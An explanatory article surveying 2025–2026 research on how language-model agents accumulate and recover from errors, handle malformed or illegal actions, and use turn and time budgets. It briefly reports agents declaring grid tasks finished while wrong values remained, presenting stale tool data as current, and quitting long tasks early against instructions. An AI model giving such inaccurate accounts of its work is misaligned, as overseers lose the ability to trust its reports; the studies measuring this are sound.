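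The first experiments used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), without a reasoning phase. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, that would mean an accuracy of about 95% or lower per step. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when that was their only task, so the main difficulty was keeping the total up to date.

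The researchers also scored each turn by itself, counting it as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A mistake on turn 5 doesn't automatically make turn 6 wrong. Accuracy on this more lenient measure still fell as the conversation went on, so the model was making new mistakes more often.

Accuracy might fall over many turns because the conversation grows longer, or because the model is affected by the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. If every earlier reply is correct, any fall in accuracy since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong replies increases, the mistakes themselves reduce accuracy.

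Models became less accurate over many turns even when the history was correct, and they became less accurate still when it contained errors. Only the first effect shrank in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors to it. This tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in its context is called self-conditioning.

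Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from training, which rewards a model for predicting how a text continues. A transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. This would explain why size doesn't help, since larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context. The experiment shows the effect but doesn't test this explanation.

The attempted remedies had mixed results. Telling the models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled its context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better. However, a running sum is unusually well suited to such deletion, because the only earlier information the task requires is the latest total.

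The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed runs from three benchmarks with more realistic tasks. They estimated that 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because they searched for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes, which an agent might do for other reasons.

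### Do thinking models escape?

Thinking models, which reason at length before each reply, did far better on the running sum. When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier reply was wrong. Prompting the Gemma3 models to work step by step didn't make them as resistant to earlier errors.

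The researchers offer two possible reasons. Thinking models receive extra training that rewards correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The harness also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons from scratch each turn. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

This part of the experiment covered only one family of models on one very simple task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, though not on the running sum. They put one or two failed solutions to a problem in the prompt, told the model to check them, and asked for a new solution. All 11 models they tested were reasoning models. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged with equal weight across four mathematics competitions.

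| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 |

Qwen3 thinking models, which had ignored their mistakes in the running sum, lost a good deal of accuracy here. A likely reason is that a wrong total on turn 60 has no bearing on how to do turn 61, whereas a failed proof suggests an approach to the problem the model still has to solve. Cheng and colleagues found evidence of this in a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. The models' new attempts were structurally closer to the wrong draft than their unaided attempts were. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore the lost accuracy.

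Most of the drafts came from other models, so this isn't strictly self-conditioning. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, and its accuracy fell over successive rounds. Accuracy rose when the model instead answered many times independently and its most common answer was taken as final.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only two or three points, but the test had just 60 problems, all in mathematics. Earlier mistakes can still harm other strong models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved each of a set of spatial puzzles with and without two wrong replies earlier in the conversation. The correlation between the two rates was only 0.52, so the model could become unreliable on a puzzle it usually solved. These results suggest that thinking greatly reduces the harm from earlier mistakes in the strongest models, and that in weaker ones the benefit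 depends on the task. None of the three studies tested the strongest models of December 2026.

### How often agents recover

When an instruction arrived in pieces, the models that Laban and Hayashi tested tended to go wrong early and stay wrong. Agents that can see the results of their actions do better. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs on computer and web tasks and marked 1,403 errors. Language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked each one. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed the mistake on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

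On desktop tasks, the agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors without help. The rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On web tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors. It ran in a different harness and its record didn't have the same screenshots, so the desktop and web rates aren't a fair comparison of the models.

When agents recovered at all, they usually did so quickly, in a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web. A single recovery rate can't easily produce this pattern. If agents fixed half of their remaining errors every two steps, they would have fixed 97% after ten. Unless many runs ended soon after the error, agents must have made two kinds of mistake, some they fixed almost at once and others they hardly ever fixed. The toy model's r is at best an average of the recovery rates for the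 two kinds.

Partial recovery helped little. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Errors in easier tasks are probably easier to fix, so recovery may not explain the whole gap.

Agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents reuse what worked the first time, which would be the opposite of self-conditioning. The difference may also arise because a type of error that an agent has fixed once is likely to be easy to fix.

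### Mistakes that outlast the conversation

In the running sum, a mistake exists only in the transcript. When an agent edits files or databases, its mistakes also remain in that data, and later steps build on them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives examples such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, which can spoil every later result without causing a visible error.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in data analysis, using 68 tasks based on analyses published on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Each task is a series of requests, about 33 on average, and the agent's code and variables carry over from one request to the next. In a task about Netflix, the agent builds tables of films, uses them to pick promising markets, tries a different cutoff for a single request, and later has to go back to scores from the twelfth request.

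Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the five models, answering 48.5% of the requests correctly, followed by GPT-5.4 with 43.5%. Average accuracy across the models fell by almost 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last. Each answer is compared with the correct final result, unlike in the running sum's lenient score, so a model can lose marks on many later requests because of one bad table.

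Later requests may also be harder in themselves. Models correctly answered 44.4% of the requests that set up something new, but only 22.2% of those that required a return to an earlier version of the analysis. A coding agent classified 3,207 wrong answers to estimate how many stemmed from earlier mistakes. People who relabelled a sample without seeing the agent's labels agreed with them 81.5% of the time. Between 52% and 69% of the errors, depending on the model, came from losing track of the analysis over time. In the largest group, the model handled the request properly but used a wrong result from earlier. The tested models also took about four fewer steps per request late in a task, which left less room for checking.

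Xu and colleagues tested whether deleting old results would help. They cleared all of GPT-5.4's variables once during each task but kept the conversation, so the model could rebuild whatever it needed. They then compared its later answers with those from a run without a reset. The reset raised accuracy slightly in tasks where the original run had gone badly or moderately well, but lowered it substantially where the original run had gone well.

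This fits the idea that a reset discards useful work along with errors, but chance could produce much of the same pattern. The researchers grouped the tasks by their scores in the original run and then compared the reset run with those scores. Tasks that scored low partly through bad luck will tend to score higher on a second attempt, and tasks that scored high partly through good luck will tend to score lower, even without a reset. A second run without a reset would show how much of the difference is due to luck.

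Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, did the reverse by changing the history and leaving the world unchanged. In their task, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. They saved 319 runs at a point where the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over each run with one of four versions of the history. They scored each run on the next squares that needed attention, usually three and often including the wrong one. The score is the share of those squares that held the right value at the end.

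| History that the new model received | Correct squares |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| With a note containing no useful information | 50.6% |
| With a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The grid contained the wrong value in all four cases. The rewritten history included the right answer, yet the models did worse with it than with no change. They may not have gone back to the square because it looked finished. But that can't explain all of the loss, because more of it came from other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this. By contrast, most of the gain from the truthful note came from the square it named.

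The result matters because many harnesses shorten or tidy a long history to save space. Deleting old mistakes helped in the running sum, where they existed only in the conversation. A correct summary also helped in Şenol's 100-turn experiment. Neither result shows that it is safe to hide a mistake that is still in a database. Agents often leave such mistakes in place without detecting them. Of the 1,074 original grid runs that the agent declared finished, 393 still contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as successfully entered.

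In a second experiment, the researchers stopped agents just after they had changed a database in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They either kept the change or undid it, then showed the next model a message reporting success or failure. When the change was missing, models completed 45.4% of tasks after the truthful failure message and 28.5% after the false success message. When the change was in place, they completed 48.9% after the truthful message and 38.5% after the false one. When the change had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in about half of the runs with the false failure message. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, so its wording may explain part of the effect.

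A safer way to remove a mistake is to restore the agent's history and environment together. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) save matching checkpoints of both and let the agent return to one with information about what went wrong. They report higher success rates on long engineering tasks. The method works only where the harness controls the environment, because restoring a checkpoint can't undo outside actions such as sending an email.

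### Bad data that looks normal

Recovery is easier when a failure is obvious. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested this by tampering with one tool response at a time while keeping the rest the same. It ran five agents, built on four older or smaller models, through 120 scenarios covering 12 kinds of fault.

When the tool visibly failed, for example by timing out or refusing permission, the agents passed 92% of the scenarios. When it returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without an error message, they passed 47.5%. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion along with the year. Three of the five agents still presented that number as current, while the other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

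Automatic retries fixed many of the visible failures. With them, the weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B, went from passing 3 of the 10 timeout scenarios to all 10. On the stale-data scenarios, it went from passing 4 to passing 3, which is no real change. Retrying doesn't help if the tool returns the same plausible answer each time.

These pass rates measure whether an agent handles bad data honestly, which doesn't always require it to recover. An agent that reports a timeout and stops will pass. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves but took most of the visible failures from an existing benchmark, so one set may simply be harder. They call their finding a hypothesis.

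A larger study that includes newer models supports the same conclusion. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked agents how many records in a catalogue matched two or three conditions. The catalogue's software had a fault, such as ignoring one of the conditions, and returned a wrong count with no error message. Seven open models reported a wrong number in 74.0% of runs, and three GPT-5.6 models did so in 70.2%. The fault is realistic, because 11 of 15 public research databases silently returned something wrong or incomplete in response to at least one plausible mistake in a request.

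The harness can detect many of these faults with simple arithmetic. If a catalogue has 120 samples from adults, the samples from adult women and from adults who are not women must add up to 120. A service that ignores the second condition returns 120 both times, for a total of 240. Dip and colleagues had the harness send the extra requests and warn the agent when the totals didn't match.

The warning barely helped. The open models still gave a wrong number in 70.1% of runs, even though their stated confidence dropped sharply. The rate fell to 18.2% when the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count could not be determined, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%, and to 1.7% when the harness withheld any count that failed the check. In the runs with withheld counts, the agents mostly gave no number, so the check prevented wrong answers but did not help the agents recover.

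## What happens when a reply breaks the format or the rules?

When the harness can't parse a model's reply, or the rules forbid the action in it, the same mistake may bring no penalty or lose the model the game, depending on the harness's policy. In the final stage of a 2025 competition, half of the games of Secret Mafia, a party game, contained at least one such error, and some agents ranked highly partly because other players kept making them. Better output formats prevent many of these errors, but they can't ensure that an action suits the current state of the task.

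### From reply to action

A poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) processes replies in a typical way. Suppose the model responds to a bet with two sentences about its cards, then a block of JSON, a standard text format for data, containing the action "raise" and an amount. The parser first tries to read the whole reply as JSON. The two sentences make this fail, so it takes the first JSON block it can find. It then checks that the action is fold, call or raise.

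The simulator then checks whether the action is legal in the current state of the hand. If a raise isn't legal, the simulator calls instead, or folds if calling isn't legal either.

An unreadable reply, such as a long discussion of the cards with no JSON, fails in the parser. A forbidden action, such as the Colonel Blotto placement that used 21 troops instead of 20, gets through the parser but fails the legality check. A stale action also fails the legality check, although it would have passed earlier in the run. In Secret Mafia, for example, the doctor protects a player each night. Protecting Player 3 is legal on the first night, but not after Player 3 has left the game.

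The harness may reject forbidden and stale actions in the same way, but they have different causes. Placing 21 troops is an arithmetic error, while protecting an eliminated player suggests that the model is acting on an outdated game state. A researcher has to compare the action with earlier states to tell the two apart.

Bad moves that the rules allow are a separate problem from illegal moves. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) classifies a move into a full Connect Four column as illegal and a blunder that the game accepts as a losing move. DeepSeek's losing rook move in the xiangqi endgame was legal, so a count of invalid actions would miss it.

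### One mistake, four scores

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much the policy matters. In each round, two players privately choose to cooperate or defect. In *MINDGAMES*, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In this made-up game, both players have cooperated for four rounds, so the score is 12–12. In the fifth and last round, the opponent cooperates again. The model chooses to defect but leaves out the square brackets the format requires.

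| Policy | What the harness does | Final score (model–opponent) |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Asks again, and the model adds the brackets | 17–12 |
| Skip | Cancels the round | 12–12 |
| Default | Enters "cooperate" for the model | 15–15 |
| Forfeit | Ends the game and removes the model's points | 0–12 |

The same missing brackets lead to a win in one case, a draw in two and a loss in another. The effect of the default also depends on the opponent. If the opponent had defected in the last round, the model would have lost 12–17 under the default but drawn 13–13 after a successful retry.

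Some harnesses combine these policies. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that combines them differently for each game. In chess, a model loses the game if its three retries all fail. In poker, it gets one retry, and if that fails, the harness checks for it, or folds if there is a bet to match. In Werewolf, a relative of Mafia, a model that keeps sending unreadable replies misses its turn.

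Retries can hide how unreliable a model is. The poker simulator allows up to 60 attempts to produce a readable reply, so a model that needs 59 can score the same as one that needs only one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore counted the retries in chess, where the harness doesn't list the legal moves or explain why it rejected a move. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. These models date from early 2026 or before.

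In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. One common error was leaving the king in check. Weaker models probably reach more positions where their king is under attack and few moves are legal, so their own earlier play may explain part of the gap between weaker and stronger models.

Skipping a turn after an invalid reply avoids repeated attempts, but the wording of the error message can then affect the model's next action. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark based on a cooperative bomb-defusal game, replaces an unreadable reply with "do nothing" and explains the problem on the next turn. It never allows a retry, even when the clock is paused, so that paused and live runs follow the same policy. When the message included an instruction to produce a valid action, models tended to resend the failed action without considering the new state, so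 the action could be out of date.

An error can also only use up a turn. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, an illegal action uses one step and leaves the puzzle unchanged.

### How runs ended in AgentBench

In AgentBench, a 2023 benchmark with eight environments, Liu and colleagues sorted runs into five outcomes. A run was "complete" if it ended normally, whether or not the model had succeeded. Three other outcomes covered runs that ended because the history exceeded the model's context limit, the reply had an invalid format, or the action was invalid. The fifth, "task limit exceeded", covered runs that used up their turns or got stuck repeating the same text. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome in four of the eight environments.

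| Outcome | Database | Card game | Household | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 37.9 | 51.2 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| Context limit exceeded | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Invalid format | 53.3 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Invalid action | 0.0 | 10.2 | 64.1 | 0.0 |
| Task limit exceeded | 8.0 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 82.5 |

The differences come partly from the harness. The database environment checked the format strictly and allowed no retries, so one badly formatted reply could end a run the model might otherwise have completed. The household environment offered many actions on each turn, and models often wrote an action that wasn't available. In the puzzles, models asked yes-or-no questions until they ran out of turns.

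Overall scores were scaled so that the 27 models averaged 1. GPT-4 led with 4.01, followed by Claude 2 with 2.49. Models available only through a company's interface averaged 2.15, and open models averaged 0.51. These models are all long out of date, but the figures show how uneven early agents were. GPT-4 completed 78% of the household tasks, while several open models completed none.

### Errors in 29,571 games

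*MINDGAMES* has a much larger record of such errors. Its competition, part of the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, drew 944 agents from 76 teams. They played 29,571 recorded games, first on an open ladder from July to October 2025 and then in a final stage that ended in November. One division was limited to open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other had no size limit.

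Two of the games were Colonel Blotto and a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In a third, Codenames, one player on each team gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick the right words from a board. The clue may not contain any word on the board. In a fourth, Secret Mafia, two of six players secretly work together to eliminate the rest, who try to identify them and vote them out.

| Game | What happens after an invalid action | Games with an error, first stage | Games with an error, final stage |
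|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Mafia | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player; the harness corrects invalid doctor and detective actions | 77.9% | 50.3% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue ends the game | 85.4% | 38.6% |
| Colonel Blotto | Two invalid actions in a row lose the game | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The harness enters "cooperate" | 0% | 0% |

These error rates don't rank the games by difficulty, because the games handle invalid replies differently. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a simple choice of actions, but its error rate is zero partly because the game replaces an invalid reply with a default action. An agent could have sent nonsense in every decision round without adding to the error count. In Colonel Blotto, every recorded error ended the game, so the count apparently leaves out mistakes that an agent fixed on its second try.

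In the final stage, all 339 Codenames errors were illegal clues. A player who gives "soup" as a clue when "soup" is on the board has followed the format but broken the rules. In Colonel Blotto, by contrast, 114 errors were unreadable replies and 11 were illegal placements.

Secret Mafia had 399 invalid moves and 45 attempts to protect a player who was already out. *MINDGAMES* attributes both to outdated beliefs about the game. This explanation fits the 45 attempts well, but an appendix classifies 79.7% of the failures in this game as replies the engine couldn't parse, and a model can send such a reply even when its beliefs about who is still playing are correct.

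### Why errors fell, and what helped

Errors fell between the two stages in all three games that had any, but the stages had different players. Only teams that had qualified played in the final, and the number of agents dropped from 399 to 55 in Secret Mafia and from 232 to 47 in Colonel Blotto. Some of the improvement must therefore come from weaker agents leaving.

The mix of errors also changed. In Colonel Blotto, illegal placements fell from about 6% of games to less than 1%, while unreadable replies fell only from about 10% to 8%. Team Odyssean's small-model agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games, accounting for about three fifths of all Colonel Blotto errors in the final stage.

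The teams with the fewest errors usually had a program check the model's actions, or trained the model on the results of such checks. Team In2AI trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a program that ended the game whenever the model broke a rule, and the model received a penalty for the step responsible. In the final stage, this agent made no errors in 98 games of Colonel Blotto and erred in 4 of 69 games of Codenames.

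Team STARS had its agent write and run code to calculate legal placements and filter out illegal clues. The agent made no errors in 105 games of Colonel Blotto but gave illegal clues in 17 of 69 games of Codenames. Checking a clue against 25 words is easy for a program, so the illegal clues may have occurred because the model had to write the check itself.

Secret Mafia also requires an agent to remember who has said and done what. Team RLGaming added a memory of earlier statements to its agent, and the win rate in the team's own tests fell from 25.0% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on games played by a stronger model, the win rate rose to 45.0%. Another team found that memory hurt a small model without such training. Both teams were reporting on their own agents, without controlled comparisons, and they measured wins rather than invalid actions.

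### Winning because others fail

In a multiplayer game, one agent's errors affect everyone's results. RLGaming's agent finished first among the small models in Secret Mafia. It made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129, and 61 games ended because of another player's error. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, versus 8 to 12 for a full game, which left little time for deception or deduction. *MINDGAMES* calls this an error-survival confound, meaning that a high rank may come from outlasting players who break the rules.

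A few unreliable agents can cause most of the problems because each game has six players. The agent ranked fifth among the small models made errors in 111 of its 132 games.

Avoiding errors doesn't explain the whole ranking, however. Odyssean's agent for Secret Mafia made no errors in 106 games but won only 46.2% of them and finished third. RLGaming's agent won 73.1%, and the second-placed agent won 64.4% despite making errors in 10 games. The difference could be skill at the game, though the roles and opponents the agents drew may also have contributed.

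The confound also affects part of the Colonel Blotto ranking, which *MINDGAMES* considers one of the more reliable. The top three small models rarely benefited from an opponent's error. The fourth-ranked model, from team Corleone, won 39.9% of its 183 games, or about 73, and opponents forfeited 71. Almost all of its wins were forfeits, so its rank is very little evidence of how well it places troops.

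*MINDGAMES* suggests that when more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length, the ranking mostly reflects who survives other players' mistakes. The organizers also released a fixed set of opponents with fairly low error rates, which researchers can use to test new agents.

### What a better format can fix

A better format should remove many errors if most of them are unreadable replies. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 62.1% of mistakes were unreadable replies and 37.9% were illegal moves. Of 76 models, 54 had games that ended abnormally, usually because the model had sent too many replies without a recognizable action. Most of Qwen 3.7 Max's forfeits at xiangqi had the same cause.

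In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran AgentBench in a new harness to test the effect of a different format. The original harness searched the model's text for an action, and the new one used structured tool calls, in which the model fills in named fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Judging by the records, most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain came from fewer parsing failures. The prompts and other parts of the harness changed too, and both models did worse on the card game, so the format can't account for every difference. Even so, the original database scores understated what these models could do.

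Structured calls don't remove all format errors. When Zhu and colleagues ran newer models in the same harness, parsing failures made up 16.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's failures and 37.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B still sometimes called tools incorrectly or called tools that didn't exist.

Fixing the format can also expose unsafe behavior. On a safety benchmark, the scorer rated 31.2% of Llama 3.1 70B's interactions as safe in the original harness but 21.0% in the new one. Qwen2.5 72B's share dropped from 37.3% to 22.9%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that parsing failures had prevented some unsafe actions from taking effect, so an agent that can't operate its tools may look safer than it is.

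### A valid format can carry the wrong action

Format rules are usually fixed before a run starts, but the set of legal actions, A(sₜ), depends on the current state. For example, a format can require the doctor in Secret Mafia to name a player from 0 to 5, but it doesn't exclude players who are already out.

In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game in which each side sees only part of the map, the engine rejected 295 of 5,258 actions, or 5.6%. In 101 cases, the model chose a square it couldn't see, and in 55 it gave orders to a unit it didn't have, sometimes because the unit no longer existed. In another 14, it attacked a square with no valid enemy target. These three errors make up 58% of the rejected actions. Only 14 of the 295 named an unknown type of action, an error that a fixed format can easily prevent. Some of the 101 cases may come from misunderstanding how far units can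 see rather than from an outdated picture of the map.

A harness can update the list of legal actions every turn, as the xiangqi harness did. *MindTopo* has this option, but it is off by default. Showing the list isn't always enough, since models in *LLM CHESS* sometimes chose a move that wasn't on it. The harness could force the model to pick from the list, but in a game with hidden information, a list of legal targets might reveal where the enemy is.

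Actions that follow the format and rules can still produce the wrong result, and this becomes the main problem as models improve. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,600 office tasks involving files, spreadsheets, calendars and messages. To succeed, a model had to complete the task without changing any unrelated file. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 49.2% of the tasks.

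The stronger models failed most often by producing wrong output. The smallest models failed most often by reaching the 30-step limit, which accounted for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. Ranaldi and colleagues inspected 400 failed runs from all the models. They attributed only 9.6% to breaking the required format, compared with 24.6% to editing a file with a name similar to the right one.

The harness's policy helps keep the share of format failures low. After a reply without JSON, the model gets one retry. If that fails, the harness records a malformed action, leaves the files unchanged, and continues the run. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.40 malformed actions per task, and EuroLLM-9B averaged 5.10. If a malformed action had ended the run, Gemini could have lost up to 40% of its runs, so even a strong model depends on the harness continuing after malformed actions.

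In one task, a secretary asked the agent to mark a building case as expired in the current year's register. The agent first marked the case in an outdated copy, then found the current register and marked the case there too. Every command was readable and legal, and the right cell had the right value at the end, but the run failed because the agent had also changed the old file.

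## What happens when the turn or time budget runs out?

A run that reaches its limit before the agent finishes the task usually counts as a failure, however much the agent has done. How often this happens depends on the task and the limit. The cap rarely mattered in the xiangqi endgames, but it ended many runs on AgentBench's puzzles.

Agents run out of turns or time for different reasons. One may have been two turns from finishing, another may have been repeating a command for an hour, and a third may have found the answer but never submitted it. Other agents stop with most of their time left. A larger budget helps only agents that were still making progress.

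In this section's tasks, the environment changes only when the agent acts or while a program it started is running. The next section covers environments that change on their own while the agent is replying.

### Why harnesses need a limit

An agent loop normally ends when the model signals that it has finished. If nothing else can end the loop, a model that fails to do so can keep making calls indefinitely, and its owner can keep paying for them. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for such loops in 6,549 open-source agent projects. Their program reads source code without running it, finds cycles that lead back to another model call or tool call, and checks whether a firm limit, such as a maximum number of turns, covers the whole cycle. The program flagged 74 cycles, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

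One confirmed case is in the LiteRAG project, which asks a model for a plan until it gets one it can parse and accept. If parsing fails, the code ignores the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens. Another is in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a message asking for "a real output" and calls the model again. Each attempt makes the conversation longer, so later calls cost more.

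Unlimited retries accounted for 17 of the 68 cases, unlimited tool calls for 16, and conversations between agents with no cap on turns for 14. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the cases could run up large bills for model calls and that 19 could fill the model's context window.

Software libraries for building agents, such as LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, let developers cap the number of steps or turns. But a developer can forget the cap or put it in the wrong place. For example, a ten-turn cap on a helper agent doesn't limit how many times an outer loop can call the helper.

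The 47 projects with code that could loop forever are about 0.7% of the total. The study didn't measure how often agents actually run out of control. It also left out agents that make no progress for reasons that don't show in the code. A turn cap would end those runs but wouldn't prevent the lack of progress.

### Where twenty turns went

Benchmarks also use limits to control costs and penalize inefficient work. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) give an early account of how agents used up such a budget. They took 50 tasks from each of five benchmarks, covering airline bookings, retail orders, computer files, customer records and medical records. Each task had a limit of 20 turns and 20,000 tokens, and they checked that every task could be solved within it. They then examined 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, and marked the first step that went wrong in each.

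For GPT-4.1, exhausted budgets caused 5 of 11 failures in retail (45%) and 5 of 6 in customer records (83%), so these shares come from very few runs. All three models are now old, which makes the figures mainly of historical interest.

In retail, the agents mostly ran out of turns. They spent four to seven turns fetching the customer's profile and orders, and many more on long exchanges with the customer or repeated product searches. In customer records, they mostly ran out of tokens. A request for support cases could return more than 200, and to get the average handling time, the agent had to write the whole list again as input to the next tool.

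Song and colleagues kept the limits the same but changed the tools so that a request for a customer's profile also returned the orders, and a request for support cases also returned the average. Budget failures fell from five to none in retail and from five to two in customer records. Only three of the five retail tasks then succeeded, so the other two apparently had another problem that the turn limit had hidden.

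### Repetition and unsubmitted work

Some agents use up their budget by repeating actions that achieve nothing. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu et al., 2025) gives agents 20 research tasks on language models, many of which involve training a model for hours. The best action during training is often to wait, and the platform provides a sleep command for this. Claude Sonnet 4 paused correctly, but GPT-5 began a rapid loop of actions once training started, which ended its runs early.

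GPT-5 averaged 60 points on tasks that involved building software around a model, the highest of the four models tested. The reference solution gets about 80 on the same scale. GPT-5 scored almost nothing on tasks that involved designing a training objective or a reward. Inability to write code is therefore unlikely to explain the loop. Self-conditioning could contribute to this kind of failure, but Wu and colleagues did not test for it.

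Other agents carry out several operations but reach the limit without submitting a final answer. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this "failure to commit" in *LifelongAgentBench*, where they tested small and medium-sized open models on tasks involving databases, an operating system and a store of linked facts. On a database question, the harness compares the submitted result with the correct one, so an agent that has already retrieved the right rows will score zero if it keeps running queries until its turns are gone.

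A similar failure occurred with much newer models in *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark in which 11 agents built parts of the software used to develop AI. In one of the six tasks, each agent built a coding harness. The researchers then ran each harness with three models (GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3) on five programming problems, with four hours for each run.

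In a harness built by GPT-6.1 Sol, the model GLM 5.3 was writing a kernel, a small program that has to run fast on a graphics processor. GLM sent five replies that contained only reasoning and filled the 20,000-token maximum. The harness ended any run after six turns without a tool call, and this one stopped after about an hour, before the kernel was in the file the grader would check. The run still had three hours left, but it had hit two smaller limits, on reply length and on turns without a tool call.

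### Stopping with time left

In one InnovatorBench run, a training job needed about 10 hours and the agent had about 21 hours left. The agent noted that training was slow and its time was limited, then stopped the job to try something simpler. Wu and colleagues call this impatience and say it led to a worse result. This is a single case, but agents in *SINGULARITY-BENCH* also often stopped too soon.

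One of its tasks gives an agent 12 hours to improve a small language model before a fixed final stage of training. Four of the 11 agents used only 1.7 to 4.2 hours. The reasons included declaring the work finished too soon, misreading the clock, and ending the session while the agent's own training job was still running.

A formatting error can have the same effect. In another 12-hour task, MiniMax M3 sent a malformed tool call after 53 minutes. The harness, Codex, treated the call as ordinary text and ended the session. Training stopped before the agent had saved anything, and the submission failed.

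Zhou and colleagues examined one task more closely, in which the agent builds a program that serves a large language model to many users. The score is simulated income per hour of GPU time, and a widely used program written by people earns $8.18. The researchers reran Claude Opus 5.5 at four settings below its maximum reasoning effort. It ended its session early every time, though it had been told to use the full 12 hours.

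The four runs lasted 3.8, 7.2, 9.4 and 10.9 hours, and programs from longer runs earned more. The program from the 7.2-hour run earned $7.31, and the one from the 9.4-hour run earned $11.07. More reasoning effort didn't always mean a longer run, since the 7.2-hour run had a higher effort setting than the 9.4-hour run.

Time may not be the main cause of the difference in income, because there was only one run at each setting and the programs had different designs. For example, the program from the 7.2-hour run lacked a technique for drafting several words ahead that the programs from both longer runs used. GPT-6.1 Sol's results also show that using all the time isn't enough to earn a high income. In three of the runs at its four lower settings, it worked until minutes before the deadline. In the fourth, it misread the clock and stopped after 7.5 hours. None of the four programs earned more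 than $6.29.

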